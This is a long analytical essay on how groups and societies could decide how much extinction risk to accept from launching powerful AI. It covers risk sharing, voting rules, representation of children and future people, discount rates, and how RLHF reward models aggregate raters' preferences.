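| 100 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The group's rate again falls towards Rose's, but Tom has less reason to complain because he was paid early for giving up later income. He must still keep to the deal in year 50, when he has little left, and Gollier and Zeckhauser assume that people can make such commitments.

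Some of the wealth from AI could be divided this way. If Tom expected AI to make everyone rich in 2050, he could borrow from Rose now and repay her then. But borrowing wouldn't make AI launch earlier or bring back anyone killed in a catastrophe.

### Sharing financial risk and sharing extinction risk

Groups can often take larger financial risks than any of their members could alone. Economists measure risk tolerance as an amount of money. Roughly speaking, someone with a risk tolerance of $2,000 is indifferent between accepting and refusing a coin toss that wins $2,000 or loses $1,000. In 1968 the economist Robert Wilson showed that when a group divides a risk efficiently, its risk tolerance is the sum of its members' tolerances.

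*Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* (Smith, 2004) gives an example of three shareholders with risk tolerances of $2 million, $3.33 million and $3 million. Their combined tolerance is $8.33 million, and for small risks their best shares are 24%, 40% and 36%. None of them would alone accept a coin toss that wins $7 million or loses $3.5 million. But if they divide it in those proportions, the first shareholder would win $1.68 million or lose $0.84 million, which is acceptable, and the other two also benefit from taking their shares.

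Wilson's result has conditions. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1989), in *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision*, assume that members agree about the probabilities and can divide gains and losses however they like. Even then, a group behaves like one sensible person only if its members' utility curves belong to the same family. Otherwise, the better of two gambles may depend on how the members would divide the money.

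Extinction violates the most basic of these conditions, because nobody can take a smaller share of it. Foldes and Rees make a similar point about public projects in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*. The theorem, an influential result by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind, implies that a government can ignore a project's risk if it spreads the gains and losses across enough taxpayers. Foldes and Rees object that this fails for public goods, because one person's benefit doesn't shrink when more people share the good.

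Extinction is a public harm, so a larger population can't bear more extinction risk in the way that a larger group of shareholders can bear more financial risk. If 8 billion people share a 1% chance of losing $8 billion, each has a 1% chance of losing a dollar, but if they share a 1% chance of extinction, each has a 1% chance of dying, and adding more people wouldn't lower it. Older people who wanted an early launch could pay younger people to agree to it, but the payment wouldn't reduce anyone's chance of dying.

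### Three people, three rules

A group that can't divide a risk needs some other way to decide how much to accept. Three people from the previous section have 60, 40 and 10 years left to live, and each has a discount rate of 3%. The middle columns give the value of their remaining lives in discounted years.

| Years left | Value without a launch | Value after a successful launch | Acceptable risk |
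|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 21.4 | 32.6 | 34% |
| 40 | 18.2 | 32.6 | 44% |
| 10 | 7.7 | 32.6 | 76% |

If a launch requires everyone's consent, the group accepts a risk of up to 34%. If the majority decides, the limit is 44%, because the median voter is always on the winning side. If the group adds up its members' discounted years of life, the total is 47.3 without a launch and 97.7 after a successful one. It then accepts a risk of up to 1 − 47.3/97.7, or about 52%.

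If the risk is 50%, a launch would make the youngest person lose 5.1 discounted years on average and the middle person lose 1.9, while the oldest would gain 8.6. The total would rise slightly, so a group that adds up life-years would launch even though two of its three members would be worse off.

Requiring unanimity lets the most cautious person decide, and in a population of millions that person might accept no risk. Majority voting avoids cycles here because each voter has a single limit, but it ignores how much people stand to gain or lose. If the oldest person would accept a 99% risk instead of 76%, the result would still be 44%. Adding up everyone's gains and losses accounts for their size, but it gives people a reason to exaggerate.

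Adding up people's welfare also requires a way to compare one person's with another's. The 52% figure assumes that a discounted year of life is worth the same whoever lives it. Treating the value of each person's remaining life without a launch as equal would raise the figure the group accepts to 60%, because a successful launch multiplies the oldest person's total by more than four. Treating each person's possible gain as equal would lower it to 46%.

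Changing the scale doesn't change what any of the three would choose alone, so their choices can't show which scale is right. The same problem arises for Rose and Tom, who would accept a 13% risk if they added up their discounted welfare directly, but a 23% risk if each person's whole future counted equally.

### When people disagree about the probabilities

The best-known argument for adding up welfare is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each person judges a gamble by its expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. If the group judges gambles in the same way and respects unanimity, its utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

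U = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

The theorem doesn't determine the weights λ. The answers of 46%, 52% and 60% all fit the formula, with different weights. Smith thinks the comparisons needed to choose the weights are difficult in practice, and notes that many critics think the formula neglects fairness. For example, if two patients with equal weights would benefit equally from a single dose of medicine, the formula treats tossing a coin for it as no better than choosing one of them directly.

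Harsanyi's result also depends on people agreeing about probabilities. Suppose Dora is a lawyer and Emil is a builder, and a new AI will replace one of their professions. Whoever keeps their job gains 10 units of welfare from cheaper services, and the other loses 12.

| Outcome | Dora | Emil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces lawyers | −12 | +10 | −2 |
| AI replaces builders | +10 | −12 | −2 |

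Dora is 80% sure that the AI will replace builders, and Emil is 80% sure that it will replace lawyers. Each therefore expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6 units, so both support the launch. But one of them will gain 10 units and the other will lose 12, so their total welfare will fall by 2 whichever profession the AI replaces. A group that gives them equal weights would therefore reject the launch whatever probabilities it assigned to the two outcomes, even though respecting unanimity requires it to accept.

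They agree only because they have opposite beliefs, which can't both be right, so a group could reasonably ignore their unanimity. They could also bet against each other on which profession the AI would replace if someone launched it elsewhere, without paying for the launch. Jackson and Yariv report that the economist Philippe Mongin proved more generally that no common probability can properly represent people whose probabilities differ. They point out that discounting raises a similar problem, since a discount factor gives weight to a date much as a probability gives weight to an outcome.

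Disagreement is easier to handle when people can divide money. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) corrected part of Wilson's work on groups with different beliefs. It showed that linear contracts, such as fixed percentages of a payoff, are sufficient but not necessary for such a group to form a syndicate. After human extinction, nobody would be alive to receive compensation under any contract.

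The conflict between Dora and Emil arises because they differ in both their beliefs and the outcome they want. People who disagree only about the chance of extinction may not have this problem. In the three-person example, success is worth the same to everyone and a catastrophe kills them all. If each person favoured a launch based on their own estimate of the risk, the group would still favour it after averaging those estimates and adding up life-years.

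Averaging estimates can give one person a lot of influence, much as averaging discount factors does. Suppose ten people would each launch an AI system if the risk of extinction were at most 2%. Nine of them think the risk is 0.1% and one thinks it is 50%. The average is 5.1%, so the group would not launch, but it would if it used the median estimate of 0.1%.

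## Whose preferences should count

Under Harsanyi's theorem, a group should add up its members' welfare, but the theorem doesn't determine how much each member counts or who the members are. Launching a powerful AI would also affect children, who can't vote, and people who haven't been born. Some proposals keep an equal vote for every living adult. Others give more influence to those with the most at stake, to parents, to future people or to the worst off.

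### One vote for every adult

Equal voting gives every adult the same respect, and nobody has to judge whose opinion is worth more. It is also hard to abuse, whereas a government that could weight votes by patience or caution could often set the weights to pick the winner.

The people with the longest futures have no vote. Defenders of equal voting can reply that adults don't vote only for themselves, and some experimental evidence supports this. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) had groups of five people play as successive generations. Each generation shared a pool of 100 units, from which each person could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or less, the pool refilled for the next generation. If it took more, all later generations got nothing. After each generation there was an 80% chance of another.

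When people decided individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10 units. Yet of the 18 pools that were due to pass to a second generation, only four survived, and none lasted to a fourth. In another 20 games, group members voted on how much each would take, and everyone received the median of the five proposals. All 20 pools lasted until the game ended.

Much of the difference comes from how many moderate members a group needs. A vote protects the pool if three of the five members are moderate, but without a vote, one greedy member can ruin it. If 68% of people are moderate and groups form at random, about 81% of groups have at least three moderate members, but only 15% have five. Voting also raised the share of moderate members to 88%, probably because people no longer feared others would take more.

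The vote worked only when it bound everyone. In simulations based on the participants' choices, 84% of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound all five people, compared with 1.5% when it bound only three. A pause in AI development that some companies or countries could ignore might fail for the same reason.

Voting can't help later generations if most voters prefer to take more for themselves. Katsuki and Hizen (2020), in *Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?*, had 144 Japanese students vote in groups of three, in a sequence of six generations. The first group could take 3,600 or 2,700 yen. Each time a group took the higher amount, both options shrank by 900 yen for the groups after it. In simulations that combined the students' votes at random, groups chose the lower amount only 9% of the time.

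Katsuki and Hizen think their game was harder than Hauser and colleagues' game because greed only reduced what later groups received, while in Hauser and colleagues' game it destroyed everything. Extinction would also destroy everything, but launching an AI might carry a 5% risk of extinction, whereas taking too much in Hauser and colleagues' game was certain to destroy the pool. Voters may be less careful when the loss is only a possibility.

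Equal voting could also include more young people. The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations (2024) proposes that citizens of any age should be able to register to vote when they feel ready. That would include a 12-year-old who wants to vote, but not a baby or anyone born after the vote.

### Votes in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue that people's power over a decision should be proportional to how much it affects their interests. In their view, equal votes suit general elections because everyone has roughly the same amount at stake. Many other decisions already give more power to people with more at stake, such as when a town decides its own affairs or shareholders vote in proportion to their shares. Giving equal power to people who are hardly affected by a decision shows little respect for those it affects most.

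They also prove that if people vote for their own interests, and each vote is weighted by the difference the choice makes to that voter, the option with the higher total welfare always wins. This removes voting cycles. The total can also give extra weight to the worse off. In the previous section's example of plans A, B and C, weighting each vote by the voter's gain or loss puts B first, C second and A last.

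The rule does not necessarily favour the young, who would lose the most years in a catastrophe, because Brighouse and Fleurbaey's definition of a stake also includes what a person could gain. The table applies this definition to the three people from the previous section, again at a discount rate of 3%. It shows how many discounted years each would gain or lose on average if the launch went ahead, or went ahead now, instead of the alternative.

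| Choice | 60 years left | 40 years left | 10 years left | Result when votes follow stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch at a 50% risk, or never | −5.1 | −1.9 | +8.6 | Launch |
| Launch at a 60% risk, or never | −8.4 | −5.2 | +5.3 | Never launch |
| Launch now at a 3% risk, or safely in a year | −0.5 | −0.2 | +2.1 | Launch now |

A simple majority would vote against the launch in the first two cases and for waiting in the third. If votes were weighted by stakes, the oldest person would outvote the other two in the first and third cases. In the choice between launching now and never launching, the youngest has more at stake than the oldest only when the risk is above about 55%. Weighting by stakes would favour the young more consistently if AI improved life without extending it, because people with more years left would then have more to gain as well as more to lose.

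A critic might say that if officials could measure everyone's stakes, they would already know the best decision and wouldn't need a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that stakes show how strongly a decision affects people, but not which option is better for them. This reply works well for a new road, where the people living beside it clearly have the most at stake but may disagree about whether they want it. It is less convincing for the launch, since the number of years a person has left determines both the size of their stake and, in this model, how they should vote. A vote would still reveal things the model leaves out, such as concern for descendants, but then the calculated stakes would be wrong too.

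### Parents voting for their children

In 1986 the demographer Paul Demeny suggested that parents should vote on their children's behalf until the children come of age. The idea is now called Demeny voting, though fathers of four or more children already had a second vote in the French protectorates of Tunisia and Morocco between the world wars. Germany's parliament and the drafters of Hungary's new constitution in 2011 discussed versions of it, but neither country adopted it.

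The best argument for Demeny voting is that children are citizens whose interests should count, and parties have little reason to compete for people who can't vote. In Japan, 29% of the population is over 65 and only 12% is under 15. The Conversation's *Votes for kids* argues that parties would offer fairer policies to the young if millions of extra votes depended on it. Demeny voting would also exclude nobody, unlike proposals to take votes away from the elderly.

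J. D. Vance, later the US vice-president, made a similar proposal in a July 2021 speech while running for the Senate. He wanted to give children votes that their parents would control. But he also said that people without children were less invested in the country's future and perhaps should have less of a voice. After critics revived the speech in 2024, he called the idea a thought experiment.

Vance argues that parents deserve extra votes because they care more about the future. The argument about children's rights doesn't depend on this claim, because it treats the extra vote as the child's and the parent only casts it. The evidence for Vance's claim is mixed at best. Panel studies have found only small changes in opinion after a first birth, and many childless people leave money to others.

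Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that someone should represent children, but they reject extra votes for parents. They argue that parents usually know what their own child needs now, but are no better than other adults at judging children's long-term political interests, so the whole electorate could represent children on major issues. They add that building institutions on the assumption that childless people don't care about later generations would be insulting, and that the assumption could be self-fulfilling. Supporters of Demeny voting can answer that the whole electorate already has this responsibility and that nobody loses votes for neglecting it.

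In the United States, extra votes for parents might not make AI policy more cautious. Parents in YouGov's surveys were more likely than other adults to expect AI to have a positive effect on their own lives. If parents are a quarter of adults and each gets one extra vote, which would roughly match the number of American children, the share of votes held by people who expect a positive effect rises from 31% to 34%. This is only weak evidence of how parents would vote, because someone can expect to benefit from AI and still want to slow it down.

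The experiments on parents are discouraging. *母親のパラドックス* ("The mother's paradox"; Kamijo, 2019) describes an online experiment with 2,000 Japanese people, half of whom had children under 18. Each participant received 100 yen and voted on how much everyone should donate to organisations working for future generations. The median vote decided the amount. Half of the participants voted under the usual rule, while in the other half, parents cast a second vote on behalf of their children.

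Donations were lower when parents had the extra vote. People without children under 18 voted much the same under both rules, but parents proposed smaller donations, especially in the votes they cast for their children. The change came from mothers. Under the usual rule, they proposed about 12 yen more than other women, after adjustment for age, income and several other characteristics. With the extra vote, this difference almost disappeared. Fathers did not differ much from other men under either rule.

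Kamijo suggests that the second vote made mothers think about what their own child would want, which isn't always what is best for future generations. In Gazmararian's experiments, by contrast, thinking about children made people slightly more willing to make sacrifices for the next generation. The results may differ because Kamijo's parents had to act for a particular child, who might well prefer to keep the money. A parent who votes that way is arguably doing what parents are supposed to do under Demeny voting. Kamijo's result is therefore a bigger problem for people who want Demeny voting to protect the distant future than for those who want it to represent children.

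*Proxy Voting for Future Generations* (2023) reports a smaller experiment with 54 visitors to a university festival in Japan. In each group of three, two people represented the present generation and voted on how to divide money with a third, who represented the future and had no vote. They could give the third person less than themselves, the same or more. The researchers gave one of the two voters a second vote to cast on the third person's behalf, choosing parents of young children for this role when possible.

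The share of votes for giving the third person at least as much rose from 47% to 52%, which could easily be due to chance. Five of the 18 people with a second vote used it for the option that was worst for the person they represented. Older participants were more generous than younger ones, but parents were less generous than non-parents of the same age. The comparison between parents and non-parents is uncertain because only six of the voters aged 36 or over had no children. Five of those six chose one of the generous options under ordinary voting, compared with seven of the 13 parents.

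Support for giving children's votes to their parents depends partly on who would benefit. Katsuki and Hizen cite a Japanese survey in which 68% of parents with children below voting age approved of the idea, compared with 45% of childless adults and 32% of parents whose children were all old enough to vote. Another proposal would give children's votes to the youngest adults, on the theory that an 18-year-old's opinions are closer to a 15-year-old's than a 45-year-old parent's are.

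### Representatives for future people

Parents can vote only on behalf of children who already exist. A society could represent people not yet born by giving some voters an extra ballot to cast on their behalf, or by appointing someone to speak for them.

*Voting on Behalf of a Future Generation* (2019) describes a test of extra ballots with 321 Japanese students. Pairs of voters decided how to split money with a third person, who represented the future. They could give everyone 500 yen, or take 600 yen each and leave the third person 300 yen. With one vote each, just over a third of voters chose equal shares. When one voter in the pair got a second ballot to cast for the future, about 70% of these extra ballots went to equal shares, but only 31% of the same voters' own ballots did.

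Voters without a second ballot reacted differently depending on whether they knew its purpose. When they did, 38% chose equal shares, about the same as before. When they knew only that the other person had two votes, the proportion choosing equal shares fell from 35% to 30%, perhaps because the arrangement seemed unfair. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Hearing the voice of future generations*, Kamijo, Hizen and Saijo found that some voters became less generous when another person received a vote for the future. A real reform might provoke the same reaction, especially from people who saw the extra votes as a favour to their opponents.

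Katsuki and Hizen also tested extra votes in their six-generation game. Groups chose the sustainable option 9% of the time with ordinary voting, 15% when one of the three members had an extra vote, and 17% when all three did. Only about half of the extra votes went to the sustainable option.

Speaking for future people seems to work better than casting an extra ballot for them. In an earlier experiment with the same game, Kamijo and other researchers let each group of three talk for ten minutes before choosing. The share of sustainable choices rose from 28% to 60% when one member was assigned to negotiate for later generations. A speaker can change the other two members' minds, whereas an extra ballot adds at most one vote. The effect might be weaker among politicians with firm positions than among three strangers dividing a few thousand yen.

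It is also unclear how much influence these representatives should have. If humanity lasts another 10,000 years with 100 million births a year, a trillion people will be born, about 125 times as many as are alive now. If votes were proportional to numbers, people alive now would have less than 1% of them. Most proposals avoid this by giving the representatives a small fixed role, such as a right to speak or to delay a law. That is more acceptable to living voters, but the size of the role is a political compromise and doesn't follow from the principle that everyone's interests count equally. Future people also can't dismiss a representative who serves them badly.

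### Ethical and observed discount rates

A government can also take account of future people by choosing a low pure discount rate, without giving them representatives. Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that it was "ethically indefensible" to give later enjoyments less weight just because they come later. On this view, being born in 2150, like being born in another country, is no reason for a person's welfare to count for less.

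Nicholas Stern followed Ramsey in his 2006 review of climate change for the British government. He set the pure discount rate at 0.1%, solely to account for the chance that humanity might not survive to enjoy the benefits. The American economist William Nordhaus objected that a discount rate should match how people actually save and invest. He used a pure rate of 1.5% and also gave more weight to rising wealth.

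| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure discount rate | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| θ | 1 | 2 |
| Full discount rate | 1.4% | About 5.5% |
| Weight of welfare in 100 years | 90% | 22% |
| Value today of preventing £100 of damage in 100 years | £25 | 41p |

Nordhaus's approach has democratic appeal, because economists don't replace the public's preferences with their own. He also argued that near-zero pure rates have absurd results. He imagined a flaw in the climate that would keep consumption 0.1% lower forever, starting in 2200. Stern's assumptions would justify giving up 56% of a year's world consumption now to prevent it. With a pure rate of 1.5% and nothing else changed, the figure would be about 0.4%. A defender of Stern could answer that the sacrifice isn't absurd, because the total damage would exceed it after 560 years and then keep growing forever.

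Kenneth Arrow thought it reasonable to treat all generations alike but unacceptable to demand extreme sacrifices from any one of them, so he allowed people to give their own generation somewhat more weight. Raising θ also reduces the sacrifice, since later generations will probably be richer. But this doesn't help much with extinction, which would take people's lives, not just some of their income.

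Market behaviour is a weak guide because patience about one's own money is poor evidence of concern for the far future, and people born in 2150 can't buy or sell anything today. People's discount rates also differ, and by the theorem on time inconsistency, no fixed compromise between them can respect every unanimous preference. But these objections don't show that the public agrees with Ramsey, and a government that adopts his view may be overruling its voters.

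The choice matters a lot for AI. In the earlier example, where AI can be launched now or launched safely in 20 years, launching now is better on the all-generations view only if the risk is below 1% at Stern's pure rate of time preference, or below 13% at Nordhaus's.

### Priority for the worse off

Many philosophers believe that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this view, called prioritarianism, favours an earlier launch of superintelligence. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from success, and many of them can't wait long.

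People in poor countries may have less reason to wait than people in rich ones, because on average they have fewer years left to live. Bostrom points out that life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. Poor countries have younger populations, but this only partly offsets the gap.

Age is harder to deal with, because an 80-year-old has little time left but has already had a long life. Bostrom considers four ways to decide who is worse off.

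| Who is worse off | Who gets more weight | Effect on the launch date |
|---|---|---|
| People with fewer years remaining | The old | Earlier |
| People who have lived fewer years | The young | Later |
| People with shorter total lifespans | In rich countries, people around 80 | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| People who haven't yet had a "full cup" of about 70 years | The young | Much later |

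In the three-person example, doubling the weight of the oldest person's discounted years raises the group's limit from 52% to 58%, while doubling the weight of the youngest person's lowers it to 47%.

Bostrom rejects the second reading with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a genetic disease that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to prefer the 10-year-old just for having lived fewer years. Under the third reading their claims are equal, since both will die at 30 without the medicine.

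If medicine keeps improving at its recent pace, the third reading surprisingly implies that people around 80 are the worst off in rich countries, because they have the shortest expected lifespans. Children would live longer than today's 80-year-olds, and people who are already 100 have outlived nearly everyone. In poor countries, newborns may also be among the worst off because infant mortality is high. Bostrom doesn't work out the overall effect.

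The "full cup" reading changes the calculation most, because it makes extra centuries almost worthless. A 20-year-old in a rich country can expect to live about 47 of the 50 years before turning 70, and a successful launch might raise this to 49. If years after 70 didn't count and quality of life didn't improve, that person should accept a risk of only about 4%. If every year counted equally, someone with 60 years left would accept a risk of 96%.

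Bostrom argues that people find this view plausible because old age now often brings illness, loneliness and dependence. If AI restored people's health, life at 90 could be as valuable as life at 30. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. People who have had 70 years evidently don't think later years are worthless. A weaker version of the view is still defensible, in which later years have value but a society should first make sure that everyone reaches 70.

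A bigger problem for the argument from poverty is that poor people may not get the new treatments, and so would have less reason to accept the risk. Bostrom could reply that governments should share the treatments rather than delay them. This works only if somebody can guarantee the sharing before the launch. Even then, giving poor people's interests more weight is different from asking them, and they may not want anyone to take that risk on their behalf.

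### Preferences that change within a life

All these proposals assume each person has a single set of preferences. But people seem to become more cautious around the birth of their first child, then probably return gradually to their earlier attitude. Suppose Maya would accept a 5% risk from AI at 28, 3% at 31 with a new baby, and 5% again at 45. If the vote takes place when she is 31, it isn't obvious that only her answer at that age should count.

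Elections count people's preferences as they are on the day of the vote. This is simple, and it leaves the decision with the only Maya who can take part. But Maya at 45 will also live with the result, and Maya at 28 may have made plans that depended on it. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that becoming a parent can change people's values in ways they can't foresee, so the earlier self may be a poor judge of what the later one will want. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes combining the values of a person's past, present and future selves, with a weight for each. Maya's selves then face the same problem as Rose and Tom.

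The reason for her caution matters. If Maya is afraid of leaving her baby without a mother, that is a good reason to stay off motorbikes, but it doesn't apply to a catastrophe that would kill them both. If the birth made her realise how terrible her child's death would be, that reason will be just as good when the child is 14, so it would be a mistake to dismiss her caution as a phase. If she is just exhausted and anxious, her answers at 28 and 45 are probably better guides. The panel studies can't distinguish these explanations because they recorded only a rating from 0 to 10.

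Whether a decision is reversible matters too. If Maya votes to wait and later becomes bolder, she can vote again, but a failed launch would leave no later self to change her mind. This favours the more cautious self when her present and later selves disagree. The argument is weaker for someone likely to die during the wait, because then waiting is irreversible as well.

The problem hardly affects national votes. About 1% of American adults have had their first child in the past year, so even if their willingness to take risks fell by half a point, the national average would fall by only 0.005 points. The problem matters more when a few people decide for everyone, as in a cabinet, a company board or a citizens' assembly.

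### Group averages and individual answers

Averages for parents or for people of a certain age are a poor substitute for a person's own answer, because people within each group differ widely. Even people who know someone well can guess that person's preferences wrong. In the hospital study that Bostrom cites, the people who would make decisions for the patients consistently overestimated how willing the patients were to accept a shorter life in exchange for better health.

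Averages are easier to defend when the people concerned can't be asked. A government has to assume something about what people in 2150 will want, and a doctor with an unconscious patient may have no other information. Averages also work reasonably well for national totals, because errors about individuals partly cancel out. If few young men answer a survey, pollsters give more weight to those who do. This assumes that the missing young men resemble those who answered, but it doesn't replace anyone's actual answer.

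A statistician might go further and adjust the answers that people do give, to allow for random error. Suppose a woman rates her willingness to take risks at 8 and the average for similar people is 5. With the estimated reliability of 0.61 for self-ratings, the standard estimate of her true attitude is

0.61 × 8 + 0.39 × 5 = 6.8.

If self-ratings were as unreliable as choices between gambles (0.25), the estimate would be 5.75, closer to the group's average than to her own answer. Adjusting her answer this way makes sense for a researcher predicting her behaviour. In a vote, it would mean partly replacing her choice with other people's because they share her age or also have children. She could reasonably object even if the estimate was accurate, because a vote gives her a say in the decision as well as measuring her attitude. Asking her several times, or letting her correct a mistaken answer,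 would reduce the error without taking away her say.

Most people accept the use of a group average in setting the voting age. Some 16-year-olds understand politics better than some 40-year-olds, but the law excludes all 16-year-olds. Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend age limits for children because most children become competent at similar ages and having to wait carries no stigma. They reject further distinctions among competent adults, because publicly ranking people's moral competence would be controversial and hurtful. Their defence of age limits wouldn't justify giving 75-year-olds half a vote on the grounds that old people are on average too eager for AI or too cautious about it, since 75-year-olds would never outgrow the restriction.

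## How AI systems combine people's preferences

A chatbot's advice reflects the preferences of many people, combined without a vote. Developers first train the chatbot's language model to predict text, mostly from the internet, and then train it to give answers that people like. If a minister asks a chatbot whether to support a pause in AI development, the reply depends partly on whose preferences went into that training and how the developers combined them.

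The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters, who may be paid workers or ordinary users, see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score, to these choices. In the standard formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

e^(u(A)) / (e^(u(A)) + e^(u(B)))

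where u(A) and u(B) are the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that 73% of raters will choose the higher-scoring answer. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that it becomes more likely to write answers with high scores. Because the reward model can score any answer, the raters' choices affect conversations that none of them ever saw.

Raters' attitudes to risk can influence a chatbot's advice. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, asked 254 people to describe risky decisions from their own lives, such as whether to change careers, and to choose between a bolder and a more cautious AI answer. People who said they were more likely to take risks tended to prefer the bolder advice, but participants' choices in real-money lotteries didn't predict which advice they preferred. Since older people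 usually rate themselves as less willing to take risks, a company that hires mostly young raters might end up with a bolder chatbot.

Raters' choices also depend on their instructions. In one set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, some raters judged which answer was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. A mother might prefer a frank answer about fireworks when judging helpfulness and a guarded one when judging harm. If no rater compares answers about when to launch a powerful AI, the chatbot's answers on that question will depend on how it generalises from choices about other subjects.

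The reward model usually receives only the question and the answers, not the rater's age or whether they have children. The choices of a 70-year-old grandmother and a 25-year-old student therefore go into the same score.

### The hidden Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters differ in ways the reward model can't see, the model ranks answers by their Borda count. This voting rule scores an option by the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of answers compared equally often. Its simplest case also assumes that each rater always picks the answer they value more.

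Suppose raters compare three answers to the question of when a company should launch a powerful AI.

| Answer | Value to 55% of raters | Value to 45% of raters | Borda score | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast launch | 1 | 0 | 55% | 0.55 |
| Short pause | 0.9 | 0.8 | 50% | 0.86 |
| Long pause | 0 | 1 | 45% | 0.45 |

The fast launch beats each of the other answers by 55% to 45%, so its Borda score is 55%. The short pause loses to the fast launch and beats the long pause by the same margin, so its score is 50%. A reward model fitted to these choices would give scores of about 0.13 to the fast launch, 0 to the short pause and −0.13 to the long pause, and training would push the chatbot towards recommending a fast launch. Yet the short pause has by far the highest average value, because everyone likes it nearly as much as their favourite.

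The Borda count misses this because a comparison records which answer a rater prefers, but not by how much. A rater who thinks a fast launch would probably kill their children clicks the same answer as one who finds it slightly worse than a pause. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value, even with unlimited data. In this example, the same 55–45 splits could come from raters who hardly care and click almost at random.

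Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises American students on applying to university. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for their studies. The reward model learns to leave the grants out, which saves most users a little time but seriously harms the few who need the money. An average of values would protect the poorer students, but the paper warns that favouring whoever has the most extreme preferences can be dangerous. The two rules agree when raters' values are spread around the average in the same way for every answer. The launch example doesn't meet this condition, because raters disagree far more about the fast launch and the long pause than about the short pause.

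Raters can also gain by lying. If the 45% pretend to prefer the short pause to the long one, the short pause beats the long pause unanimously, its Borda score rises to 72.5%, and it wins. The minority get an outcome worth 0.8 to them instead of 0, and fewer than a quarter of them would need to lie for this to work. The Borda count can also reject an option that would beat every other option in a two-way vote, a known fault that *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) mentions. That happens here, because 55% of raters still prefer the fast launch to either pause.

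### Whose opinions models reflect

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) was the first large comparison of language models' opinions with the public's. The researchers put 1,498 Pew survey questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, then measured how closely the distribution of each model's answers matched that of 60 groups of Americans. A score of 1 means a perfect match. The table shows two OpenAI models, one trained only on text and a later one also trained on human feedback.

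| Age group | davinci (text only) | text-davinci-003 (human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| 30–49 | 0.791 | 0.702 |
| 50–64 | 0.785 | 0.696 |
| 65 and over | 0.770 | 0.698 |

Santurkar and colleagues list people aged 65 and over among the groups that models represented poorly, and note that OpenAI had reported almost no raters of that age for InstructGPT, a related model. But the age gap is clear in the model trained without raters and almost absent in the later model trained with them, so a lack of older raters probably doesn't explain it. Internet text is a likelier cause. The later model matched every age group worse, partly because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, while people of any age disagree with one another. Its political gap was much larger than its age gap, with scores of 0.721 for liberals and 0.661 for very conservative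 people.

Newer models show no consistent age pattern in whose values they match. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 people in 30 countries who had answered the European Social Survey. On average, the models agreed least with the youngest and oldest generations, but individual models showed quite different patterns, so how well a model matches a young or old person's values depends mainly on which model they use. Differences by income and nationality were more consistent. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with the models was 0.04 higher for people who were comfortable on their income than for those who found it hardest to manage, and 0.09 higher for Swedes than for Bulgarians.

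Neither study compared parents with other adults. Santurkar and colleagues grouped people by twelve characteristics and Wightman and colleagues by fifteen, but neither list included whether they had children.

Developers could record who their raters are. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected ratings from 1,500 people and linked each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), the participants came from 75 countries and included 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States, with each group chosen to match its country's population by age, gender and ethnicity. Each person also wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. Participants rated each answer rather than only picking the best one. They placed it on a line from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the researchers converted its position to a score from 1 to 100.

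Scores like these capture some of the strength of feeling that comparisons leave out. A reward model fitted directly to honest scores would approach their average, so in the launch example it would rank the short pause first. But raters can also exaggerate scores. If the 55% who favour a fast launch rated the short pause at 0 instead of 0.9, its average would fall to 0.36 and the fast launch would win.

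### Models' choices about risk and delay

When a user doesn't say how much risk they want to take, a model has to assume a level. Fish and colleagues tested 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and kept the 29 that were capable and consistent enough to analyse. These models were slightly more averse to risk than the 547 people in the study, and varied less. Older models also varied less than people. In *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (2024), the standard deviation of a measure of risk preference was 0.33 among people and 0.02 across repeated answers from Claude 3 Opus. If most people in a society consulted the same model, they could therefore get more uniform advice than they would from a range of human advisers, even if the average advice were the same.

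Models' answers to survey questions, such as how likely they would be to take a skydiving class, predicted how bold their advice was, but their choices between lotteries didn't. The same is true of people. Fish and colleagues found that models often treat small lotteries as arithmetic problems and choose the option with the higher average payout. A model's choice in a $10 lottery is a poor guide to what it would recommend to someone thinking of leaving a job.

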